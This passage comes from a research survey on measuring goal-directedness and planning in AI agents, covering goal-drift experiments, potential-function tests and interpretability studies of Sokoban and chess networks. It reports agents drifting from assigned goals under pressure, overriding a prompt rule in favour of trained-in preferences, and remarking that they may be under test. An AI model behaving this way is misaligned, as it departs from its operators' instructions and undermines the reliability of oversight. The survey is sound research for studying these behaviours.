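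Decoys had more effect. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the few moves that were not optimal, 75% went towards the key. A random step brings an agent closer to any particular square about half the time, so the key did attract the agent, but only modestly. In another maze, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent collected it in 67.3% of runs, which is weaker evidence of distraction because that route added no steps.

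Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the agent has a goal from the prompt and a habit from training that sometimes interferes with it. Most of this behaviour fits the description of an optimiser that makes small errors, but that description would not have predicted the direction of the errors.

The researchers also looked for a map inside the network by training probes, small classifiers that read the network's internal activity, to predict what each square of the maze contained. The better probe was right about 70 to 75% of the time. It located the agent and the goal to within two squares on average, but was much worse at finding walls. When the researchers planned routes on these decoded maps, 58% of the agent's wrong moves were right according to the map. This suggests that many of its mistakes came from an inaccurate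 map of the maze rather than from pursuing a different goal. Some of the agreement must be chance, though, because in an open grid two of the four possible moves are often optimal. The agent's moves also matched the true maze slightly better overall than the decoded one.

Another probe was used to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once. Before the model reasoned in writing, the probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time and the first five all right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time, but this is a weak baseline because routes contain straight stretches. After the written reasoning, the probe was better at predicting the next move (66.5%) but worse at predicting sequences of five or more. The network therefore holds some information about later moves, but this does not show that it uses the information to choose them. When the researchers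 replaced activity in a single layer at the positions the probes read, the agent's choices did not change.

### Goal drift

An agent at work may take hundreds of steps, compared with a few dozen moves in a maze. Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal during a task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a stock-trading simulation. They prompted the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent then received news stories and emails from clients and staff that contained arguments for the other goal but no orders to switch.

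The main score compares this run with a baseline run without pressure. If φ is the share of the available money that the agent puts into stocks that fit its goal,

drift = φ_baseline − φ_test, or 0 if this is negative.

An agent that invests 80% of its money according to the goal in the baseline run and 60% under pressure has a drift of 0.2. Negative values are set to zero, so random variation also counts as drift. If an agent with no tendency to drift scores 0.1 above its baseline half the time and 0.1 below it the other half, its average drift is 0.05.

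The four models drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 when the prompt only stated a goal of profit, and by 0.25 to 0.37 when it only stated a goal of lower emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted most from profit, scoring above 0.9. Drift fell sharply for every model when the prompt also told them to ignore the other goal completely. Much of the original drift may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since a real fund manager would also consider clients.

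In a harder version, agents were told to pursue profit first, as a means of cutting emissions later, and to switch once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell a few old ones. All the models were worse at selling what they held than at buying the right stocks with new money.

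To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was not the main problem. They then restored the first phase but replaced the agent's own replies with meaningless sentences. The more of these sentences the text contained, the worse the agent did afterwards, apparently because it copied them. They call this only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

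Copying would also explain why agents with a firm prompt resisted the emails so well. As long as the goal stays the same, an agent can keep to it by repeating what it did in the first quarter. It then resembles the earlier system that walks to position 80 out of habit. A tester can't distinguish that system from a planner until the peaks move.

### Drift from another agent's history

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. When the goal was profit and the prompt was firm, all the newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters of pressure.

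The researchers then let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 quarters, during which it drifted, and had a newer model continue from that history for ten more. Qwen3 and the version of Gemini without written reasoning generally kept drifting. Claude and Gemini with reasoning usually identified the right goal but struggled to get back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In the hardest version, where the history included a 32-quarter temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift within ten quarters. The other models typically invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks.

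All the handovers under pressure used the same GPT-4o mini run, so the results may partly reflect the particulars of that run. Prompt wording also affected the results, as GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when the prompt specified that the whole budget included stocks already in the portfolio. Without that sentence, part of its apparent drift was probably uncertainty about what to sell.

An optimiser would treat the inherited portfolio as another starting point and work back towards its goal. By that standard, GPT-5.1 was close to an optimiser in this task, while Qwen3 relied heavily on the example it was given. This difference did not appear when the models started from an empty portfolio.

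### Drift with a direction

An agent can also drift from its goal towards preferences it learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve requests in a row and a rule that favoured one value over another. In one pair of opposing rules, the first told agents to use a stored login check for speed, and the second told them to check the login again for safety. Comments in the code contained arguments against whichever rule the agent had been given. GPT-5 mini at first followed the speed rule, but by the ninth request it was breaking that rule in all ten runs. It showed no comparable drift from the safety rule.

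Copying alone does not explain this, because the agent obeyed at first and copying its early replies would have kept it obedient. An objective from training that competes with the prompt would explain it better. But the comments on the two sides were different texts, and those in favour of security may have been more persuasive. Not every model kept to privacy under pressure either, since Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from it.

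A company watching such an agent may not notice when it starts to drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes drift as hard to detect and correct while it happens, because it builds up from actions that each look plausible.

### A balance that runs away

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) reports a more dramatic kind of drift. In one task, a model has to keep two independent quantities near a target of 100. Both change at random at each of 100 steps, and the model can add any amount to either but cannot take anything away. It earns a point for every unit it adds. When a quantity is more than ten units off target, the model loses ten points for every unit of the gap. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini ten times each and read the logs.

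Both models often kept the balance for many steps and then let one quantity grow far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both quantities for about 40 steps, then kept adding to B until it was more than 200 above its target. In another, it added 15 units to B, then 20, then 25, and continued raising the amount by 5, with a few interruptions, until it was adding 325. By then B was nearly 11,000 above its target, so the model was earning 325 points a step for its additions and losing about 110,000 for the excess.

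Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that these failures resemble a runaway optimiser. They suggest that training may leave models tending to maximise when uncertain, or that models may start to imitate their own recent actions, but they do not claim to know the mechanism.

The logs fit imitation better than maximisation. The task set no upper limit on additions, so a system that was maximising B, or its points for adding, could have asked for a million units at once. GPT-4o mini instead went up in fives, as if continuing a series of numbers. In the run where B ended more than 200 too high, the last ten additions to B were 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 3, whereas a maximiser would be unlikely to shrink its additions. Both models also handled a version with a single quantity well, although a general tendency to maximise should have appeared there too.

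GPT-4o mini still kept A close to its target while B ran out of control. At the last step of the accelerating run, A was six units too low and the model added exactly six. So it could still regulate a quantity, but it had stopped doing so for B.

A tester could tell the explanations apart by starting a new run with B already 200 above its target and no history of earlier actions. If the model waits for B to fall, the earlier actions were probably driving the runaway. If it keeps adding to B from many such starts, and finds another way to raise B when someone blocks the first, it has an objective. The evidence comes from two small, older models and from logs that the researchers selected to illustrate kinds of failure, so it is a poor guide to how often current models do this.

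### The observer chooses the goal

All these tests require someone to decide which goal to look for, which is why Rajcic and Søgaard deny that the results are objective. Two more of their mouse examples show how a tester can be misled. If a maze contains no cheese, no route is better than another for finding it, so a tester can't tell a mouse that wanders at random from one that searches perfectly. If two mice are competing for the same piece, one that walks away from it may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing.

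Abel, Barreto and colleagues extend the objection beyond goals in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). An observer also has to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, whether the system is the source of its own actions, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. The choice of boundary affects how we interpret the inherited-drift experiment. If the agent is only the network, GPT-4o mini's history is part of its surroundings, and Qwen3 drifted because of outside influence. If the agent also includes the text it works from, it had already drifted before Qwen3 took over.

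Choosing a description does not make it predict well, however. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) treats the attribution of goals as a trade-off between a short description and the prediction errors it causes. Abel and colleagues likewise suggest that observers could choose between frames by their power to predict or explain. A tester can write down several descriptions before the experiment, along with what each predicts, and include conditions in which they disagree. For the trading agents, whose prompt asked for profit while the emails argued for lower emissions, the predictions might be these:

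| Description of the agent | New portfolio, under pressure | Takes over a history of drift | Prompt changes from profit to emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues the prompt's goal | Stays with profit | Returns to profit | Switches to emissions |
| Repeats the actions in its history | Stays with profit | Continues to drift | Stays with profit |
| Pursues low emissions regardless of the prompt | Drifts to emissions | Continues to drift | Favours emissions throughout |

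Menon and colleagues ran all three conditions. In the last one, they edited the prompt after 15 quarters and left the agent's own history in place. GPT-5.1 fitted the description in the top row in every condition, and Qwen3 fitted the one in the middle row. Gemini without written reasoning fitted neither, because it continued another agent's drift but switched promptly when the prompt changed. Testing only one condition would not have shown that it needs a better description.

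Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if testers state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings. They would rather observe how behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents. Testers then don't have to name a goal in advance, but to predict an agent's behaviour outside the simulation, they still have to decide what the observations have in common.

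### How these tests mislead

A task can be too easy to reveal differences between models. According to the comment on the block-building study, the best models already scored so high that the test cannot show whether later models are more goal-directed. For the same reason, Arike and colleagues advise against using their trading simulation to compare future models.

The goal in most of these experiments also comes from the prompt. An agent that keeps to it shows that it follows instructions under pressure, but not which objective it would have without them. Asking the agent about its goal isn't enough, because it can repeat the goal in its prompt without acting on it. In the 2025 trading runs, the agents' final statements about their goals agreed well with their measured drift, but several of the newer models that took over a drifted portfolio named the right goal and still failed to act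 on it. Conflicts between a prompt and preferences from training, like those in the coding study, are more informative because the agent cannot satisfy both.

Results from one environment may not carry over to another. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation in which an agent orders the queue in an emergency room and must put insured patients first, even though critically ill patients may die waiting. Most models recovered from another agent's drift much better here than in the trading simulation, and only Qwen3 kept a notable amount of drift after a handover under pressure. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 with written reasoning, which had resisted ordinary pressure in trading, was less steady in the emergency room. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, though the models may also have had views about which patients should go first.

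In some of the transcripts, agents remark that they might be in a test. An agent that suspects this may behave differently from one that believes the patients are real, and changing the conditions inside the simulation will not reveal the difference.

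## Measure whether an agent's steps run downhill on a hidden score

Testing whether an agent keeps to its goal requires naming the goal first. Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents*, avoid this by recording an agent's steps and looking for a score that explains their direction. This score, called a potential function, gives every state a number so that steps tend to go from higher numbers to lower ones. It resembles the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to forced-choice answers about preferences, but it comes from an agent's successive outputs.

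### Why the logs cancel around a loop

A state is everything the agent carries from one step to the next, such as a word or a formula. The transition probability P(f → g) is the probability that an agent in state f will be in state g after its next step. If 400 of 1,000 steps from f lead to g, the estimated probability is 0.4.

Detailed balance holds if, in the long run, the agent moves from f to g exactly as often as from g to f, for every pair of states. Writing π(f) for the share of time that the agent spends in f, the condition is

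π(f) · P(f → g) = π(g) · P(g → f).

Now let V(f) = −ln π(f), so that the states the agent visits most have the lowest potential. Rearranging gives

ln [P(f → g) / P(g → f)] = V(f) − V(g).

The log of the forward-to-backward ratio is therefore the drop in potential. A hiker who returns to her starting point has gone down exactly as far as she has gone up, and in the same way the drops around any closed loop must add up to zero. The tester can check this without knowing V. For example:

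| Step | Forward | Back | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.4 | 0.1 | ln 4 = 1.39 |
| B to C | 0.3 | 0.1 | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| C to A | 0.05 | 0.6 | −ln 12 = −2.48 |

The sum is ln 4 + ln 3 − ln 12 = 0. If we set C's potential to 0, then B's is 1.10 and A's is 2.48. The agent spends about 71% of its time in C, 24% in B and 6% in A.

If we raise the probability of going from C to A from 0.05 to 0.6, the sum becomes ln 12. The agent now travels the loop A → B → C → A twelve times as often as the reverse loop. No potential fits, because it would have to be lower at B than at A, lower at C than at B, and equal at C and A.

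The noisy climber on the line with two peaks satisfies detailed balance exactly, with a potential equal to minus the height divided by the temperature, so passing the test is a natural result for a noisy search. The planner never steps back, so its backward probabilities are zero and the tester cannot calculate the ratios. Failing the test is not evidence against an optimiser, because an agent that edits a program, tests it and records the result before the next edit goes round a loop in one direction, and may do so to reach a goal.

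### Words that add up to 100

In the first experiment, Song and colleagues gave a model a word whose letters add up to 100 when A counts as 1 and Z as 26, and asked for another such word. Given WIZARDS, a model might answer BUZZY. Each of three models made 20,000 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only 5 different valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash 13, and GPT-5 Nano 645. GPT-5 Nano's variety gave the researchers 140 three-word loops to test, and the logs cancelled to within sampling error.

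Claude's results were certain to pass the test. Claude went from most words to ATTITUDE almost every time. From ATTITUDE, it went to PERSONAL, PROBLEM or DISCIPLINE in 62 of 3,542 attempts, and the other attempts failed. Every pair of words with moves in both directions included ATTITUDE, so these pairs formed no loop to check. Virtamo's *Time reversal* shows that a process whose states connect in a tree, with no loops, always satisfies detailed balance.

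The researchers also started each of these two models from 100 words and letter strings, including nonsense such as TTTTT, and fed each answer back in for ten steps. ATTITUDE appeared in 89 of Claude's chains and 99 of Gemini's. Reaching the same end from many starting points is a mark of an optimiser, but ATTITUDE meets the task's condition no better than the words it replaced. The models may have memorised it, since it is a familiar example from motivational talks.

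### A search for formulas

The second experiment used an agent that searches for a formula to fit a dataset. At each step, a language model sees an earlier formula and proposes new ones. The researchers recorded 50,228 transitions among 7,484 formulas, using several language models and many versions of the prompt.

To estimate the potential, they chose the values of V that minimise the sum of

P(f → g) · exp(−[V(f) − V(g)] / 2)

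over all the transitions. Steps up in potential add a lot to this sum and steps down add little. For a single pair with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the best drop is ln 4, exactly as detailed balance requires. With many states, the fit has to find one set of values for all the pairs at once, so the researchers could check how well the fitted drops matched the measured log ratios.

The table gives the correlations. For the "random destinations" column, the researchers replaced each step's destination with a random state. For the last column, they simulated the same number of steps by an agent that satisfies detailed balance.

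| Agent and task | Pairs of states | Measured | Random destinations | Simulated detailed balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula fitting | 1,317 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5 Nano, words that add up to 100 | 329 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, five-letter words starting with S | 240 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5 Nano, meaningless number strings | 455 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |

The bottom row is a control in which the model's answer only set the seed for the next random string. Its loops failed the test, so detailed balance is not automatic. Where it does hold, it is only approximate, especially in the task with five-letter words. The formula result does not depend on rarely visited states, since the correlation was still 0.82 when the researchers kept only formulas with at least 50 recorded steps.

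The calculation requires moves in both directions between two formulas, but the agent moved in only one direction between 18,935 pairs, about fourteen times as many as the correlation covers. Most of these moves occurred just once, so they are weak evidence either way, though a planner's steps would mostly be of this kind. The researchers checked that the one-way moves were roughly compatible with the fitted potential, which is a much looser test.

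### Downhill, but on which score?

The fitted potential is a list of numbers, so Song and colleagues also used an automated search to find an explicit rule that calculates it from a formula's features, such as its complexity. The best rule had 49 parameters. Among the 9,769 moves with a probability above 5%, 69.56% ran downhill on this score, 25.83% ran uphill and the rest stayed level. The agent's steps had a consistent direction but were also quite noisy, so it can be described both as an optimiser and as a noisy adaptive search. The experiment did not test whether the agent, like an optimiser, would find new routes to low-potential states if researchers blocked the usual ones.

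The hidden score also differs from what the agent's users care about. The agent tended to move towards formulas with lower potential even when they did not fit the data better. For example, it may have favoured formulas that resemble those in physics textbooks. The researchers suggest making the agent less directional once it has found good formulas, because its preferred direction then no longer matches the task.

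In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked steps on the real score instead. They put 15 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in a program that repeatedly selected good solutions, prompted the model for variations and kept the best. The tasks included packing and finding a short route through 60 cities. The models that finished with the best solutions made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on one region of the possible solutions, while weaker models made large changes and drifted. Results on the route and packing tasks got worse when the researchers had some of the variations generated by a model that was about as good on a first attempt but worse at refining solutions.

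The best performers in that study searched locally, though the program's selection also gave the search part of its direction. A tester with a real score can run the same check by counting how often the model's proposal beats the solution it started from. If the steps run downhill on a fitted potential but rarely improve the real score, the potential probably describes a habit of the model.

### A model that ignores its current state

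Song and colleagues infer that language models may learn potential functions rather than sets of rules and strategies. But a much simpler system passes the same test. Suppose a model ignores its current state and always draws the next one from the same distribution q. Then P(f → g) = q(g), and

ln [P(f → g) / P(g → f)] = ln q(g) − ln q(f) = V(f) − V(g), with V = −ln q.

Every loop therefore sums to zero, even though the model is not searching. Rejecting answers that repeat the current state, as in the word task, changes the potential to −ln[q(1 − q)], but every loop still sums to zero.

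The "random destinations" control does not rule this out. It makes all destinations equally likely, so it removes the model's tendency to give some answers more often, along with any effect of the current state. A better test is whether the current state helps to predict the next one. The tester can predict steps from the overall frequency of each answer, then from separate frequencies for each starting state, and compare the two sets of predictions on steps that were not used to calculate the frequencies. If the separate frequencies do no better, there is no evidence of a search.

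Claude's next word depended somewhat on the current word, since it moved to TURKEY 1,254 times, always from BUZZY. But nearly all its other steps fit a model in which one answer is most likely whatever the current word. GPT-5 Nano and the formula agent need the full comparison.

The test also assumes that the current state contains everything that affects the next step. This is true by design in the word task, where the model sees only one word. An agent that works from a long history may never be in exactly the same state twice, so the tester has to group similar states, and the grouping may hide something that affects the next step. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives a check for this. The tester fits one model that predicts the next state from the current state and a second that also uses the previous state, then compares them with a score that penalises extra parameters. If the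 second model scores better, the groups are too coarse. A separate check tests whether the transition probabilities change during the run, as they would if the agent's goal drifted.

### Related results from repeated steps

No independent group appears to have repeated the loop test, but other studies have examined models working on their own output. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a text 15 times in a row. The versions tended to alternate between two similar forms, even when the researchers switched among four models or varied the prompt. As the rounds went on, a version became about as easy to predict from the one after it as from the one before it. This is compatible with detailed balance, because alternating between two states looks the same in reverse. The persistence of the pattern when models were switched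 also supports the idea that different models share preferred states.

The direction also depends on the instruction. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, found that repeatedly paraphrasing a text led to a stable state, while repeatedly negating it did not. A potential fitted to one loop therefore describes the model together with its prompt, and can't be assumed to carry over to a different task.

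### Systematic search and wandering

A consistent direction does not guarantee that a search covers the possibilities. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, call a search systematic if every step follows the problem's rules, the search reaches a solution, and no step is superfluous. Otherwise it is wandering. They model the cost of wandering with a tree of choices d levels deep that contains m solutions. If the searcher keeps the branch it needs with probability q at each choice, its chance of success is

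1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m.

With q = 0.9 and ten solutions, a wanderer succeeds almost every time at a depth of 5, 77% of the time at 20 and 6% at 50. It can therefore look perfect on small problems. The formula overstates success when solutions share branches, because it treats them as independent.

The researchers asked six reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to list every distinct ordering of a set of items. All the models missed a larger share as the number of orderings rose. The length of the answers may explain some of this, since three of the models had a limit of 32,768 tokens. Transcripts from another task, making 24 from four numbers, show wandering more directly. One model kept returning to a sum it had already found to equal 19, and another repeated the same loop 90 times until it ran out of tokens.

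Newer models also explore inefficiently in some settings. In *MNIST-PRO* (2026), agents move over a hidden handwritten digit and see only part of it at a time. With one type of map, GPT-5.6-Terra took 61.4 moves on average and had a revisit rate of 46.1%, while Gemini 3 models tended to stop early and miss more of the digit. An agent may need to revisit some areas to reach unseen ones, so the revisit rate does not directly measure wasted moves.

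Reasoning models do show some structure in their search. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) found that models without a reasoning stage mostly went straight to carrying out a solution, while reasoning models alternated between exploring and checking. Exploration led to checking or a fresh analysis more often in correct solutions than in incorrect ones.

Written search may still have little effect on the final choice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had models play four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. They converted 9,696 reasoning traces from 14 models into trees of the moves and replies each model considered. The models looked at most 1.8 moves ahead on average, counting both players' moves. For every model they could fit, a rule that judged only the position after the model's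 own next move predicted its choices better than a rule that used the whole tree.

They then deleted parts of the reasoning from three models and had each one choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of turns. When they restored only the paragraphs about that move and its immediate consequences, the choice changed in just 2.5% to 4.5% of turns. Restoring the deeper analysis as well made almost no further difference. This is good evidence that the models rarely acted on deep lookahead in this game. However, a paragraph about the immediate move may contain a conclusion the model reached by looking further ahead. The study also left out models whose developers publish only summaries of their reasoning, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

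A model can also search without writing anything down. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied a model that reasons in its internal activity instead of in words, and decoded its leading answer at each step. The model typically spread probability over several options before settling on one, and in 32% of cases it dropped an early leading answer, usually for the correct one. When the researchers replaced the wrong options with implausible ones, this exploration phase became 54% shorter.

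## Look inside the network for planning

Cui and Ye decoded the model's internal activity to follow a search that left no written trace. Other researchers have looked inside models for plans in a similar way. This method could distinguish the planner from the system that walks to position 80 out of habit, and it wouldn't require moving any peaks.

Each layer of a network computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. In a language model, each layer computes one list per token. If a system acts on a plan, the plan has to be represented somewhere in its activations before it acts.

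### Probes, patching and steering

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from the activations, as in the study of the maze agent. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, giving the output h · p, where h is the list of activations and p is the list of weights. A high output might mean "this box will move right".

An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, although counting in twos takes no planning.

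The information may also come straight from the text. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models write 2,000 stories and used probes to predict the type of each coming event, such as a change in the relationship between two characters. The probes did better than the base rates for at least four events ahead. But they reliably beat classifiers given only the story so far when predicting the next event, not later ones, so much of the apparent foresight may have come from what the model had already written.

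Researchers test whether a network uses the information by changing it. Activation patching needs two runs, one on a normal input and one on a slightly altered input. The researcher copies the activations at one place in the altered run into the same place in the normal run, finishes that run, and measures how much the output changes. A large change means the output depended on information at that place. Steering adds a chosen list of numbers to the activations, often a probe's weights or the average difference between the activations for two kinds of input.

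A failed intervention is hard to interpret. Jung and colleagues could raise or lower the share of social events in stories by the model OLMo, though this somewhat reduced the stories' quality. The same method did not work on Gemma in a small pilot, although their probes predicted Gemma's next events about as well as OLMo's. Gemma may not use the information the probes detected, or the intervention may have had the wrong direction or strength.

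### A game that punishes greedy moves

The clearest evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the level impossible. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used levels with four boxes in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their network earned 1 point for each box placed on a target and 10 for finishing, and lost 0.1 per step. The point for the first box is local feedback that can mislead, because a box on the nearest target may block the others.

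The network learned by reinforcement learning, without a planning program or a built-in model of the game. It is recurrent, meaning it carries activations from one move to the next, and it runs its three layers three times before each move.

The researchers trained probes to predict the network's later moves. They then used each probe to change the activations and counted how often the player's action changed to match. The smallest change that raises a probe's output to α is

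h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²,

where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared weights. For example, if h is (1, 3) and p is (2, 1), the output is 5. Raising it to 10 means adding (2, 1), which gives (3, 4).

| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (F1) | Action changed, average | Action changed, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
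| Direction in which the player will leave a square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

An F1 score is high only if the probe finds most of the cases and raises few false alarms. The "best case" column counts a success if any of the three alternative directions worked, because the network often ignored a change that would have got a box stuck. The probe for the next box predicted the network's behaviour well but had very little effect when used to change it. The probe for box directions worked for both, and it predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore call the box directions a plan that causes the network's behaviour.

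### Pacing to gain time

The network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses points for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues found that these circles give the network more time to compute, though an observer would probably call them wandering.

Most of the circles start within the first five steps of a level. When a circle starts, the box-direction probe's score is 51, compared with 68 at similar moments elsewhere, so the plan is still poor. The plan then improves about 60% faster per step than at other times. When the researchers made the network wait for six steps before its first move, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. They also retrained the network with a waiting action that was penalised less than moving, and waiting replaced many of the circles.

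The extra time also makes the network less greedy. Six steps of waiting raised its success rate by 4.7%. In the levels it solved only with this wait, the network without it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. The same network can therefore resemble a climber or a planner, depending on how much time it has to compute.

### Watching plans form

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied how a network of the same design arrives at a plan. They count a system as a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

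The probes read off a direction for each square, and together these directions traced routes across the board. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some examples the network started with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. This suggests that the network evaluates routes, but the evidence consists of selected examples.

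The evidence that the network acts on these plans is stronger. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long solution and steered the network towards the long one. Steering the last layer made the player take the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. For boxes, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The plans also appeared at about the same stage of training as the ability to solve more levels when given extra time, as one would expect if the network uses that time to plan.

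### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the procedure to individual weights. Each layer keeps 32 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for every square of the board. In 59 of the 96 channels, which the researchers call path channels, the numbers represent future movement. For instance, a high number in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

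Clearing what the path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the success rate by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. The contents of the path channels therefore matter more than their number.

The network fills these channels with kernels. A kernel is a small grid of weights that sets each square's new value from the old values of that square and its neighbours. The procedure runs as follows:

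1. Kernels that detect boxes, targets and the player activate path channels in the squares nearby.
2. Plan extension kernels lengthen each path one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Other kernels let a path turn by passing activation to a different direction's channel. These have smaller weights, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.
3. Negative values at walls and other boundaries stop the paths from spreading too far.
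4. When a path reaches a dead end, the negative value there spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, which leaves room for another route.
5. Where two directions compete for a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one remains.

In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. Both routes appeared at first, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active. They also used their account to choose a change to the network, multiplying its extension kernels by 1.4. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but after this change it could hold longer paths and solved a 40-by-40 level.

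Every step of this procedure is local, because each square responds mainly to its neighbours, but together the steps produce a route across the whole board before the player moves. A system can therefore use local operations internally without its behaviour being a local search.

### Does it meet the mechanistic definition?

Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimiser requires both an internal search and an explicit objective. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Sokoban network meets this definition.

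There is a good case that the network searches, since it holds alternative routes, removes bad ones and selects among the rest. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that it does not search. They had looked for a value attached to each plan and found none. The later account explains why they found none, since the network compares directions at a square and seems never to score a complete plan.

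The case for an explicit objective is weaker. The researchers argue that the path channels also act as a value function, a measure of how good each move is, because targets add positive values and obstacles add negative ones. But the training reward penalised every step, and the values in the channels do not reflect route length. The network usually takes the shorter route because it connects the box to the target first. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

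The network's aim of getting boxes to targets is therefore explicit enough to locate, but its preference for short routes exists only in the timing of the procedure. The network is not a mesa-optimiser if that term requires a single internal score for whole plans. A useful next test would be to copy the activity that marks a target onto an empty square and see whether the network plans a route there.

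### Look-ahead in a chess network

Sokoban practically requires planning, and the network in these studies has only 1.29 million parameters. Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, uses a larger network to suggest moves to a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies that network without the search program. On its own, the network picks a move in a single pass.

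They collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, h4 should affect its choice of first move.

The researchers altered each position slightly, in a way that affected the strong network's choice but hardly affected the weak one's. They then patched activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. Patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the unrelated squares reduced them by only 0.55 on average. A probe also predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy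 of the network.

This is good evidence of look-ahead along one line of play in difficult positions. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found signs that the network can consider more than one line and look ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves. The effects depended heavily on the type of puzzle.

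The network does not always play the move it finds by looking ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations after each layer into a choice of move. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different move. The look-ahead mechanism was still working in these positions, but the later layers favoured safe moves, and many of the winning moves were sacrifices.

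To test this explanation, the researchers steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the puzzles in which it had dropped the right answer. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed, and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Playing safe is probably useful in ordinary games, but here it overrode a correct calculation. A network can contain a planning mechanism and still act on a habit, which limits how well anyone can predict its behaviour from the mechanism alone.

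### Planning the word after next

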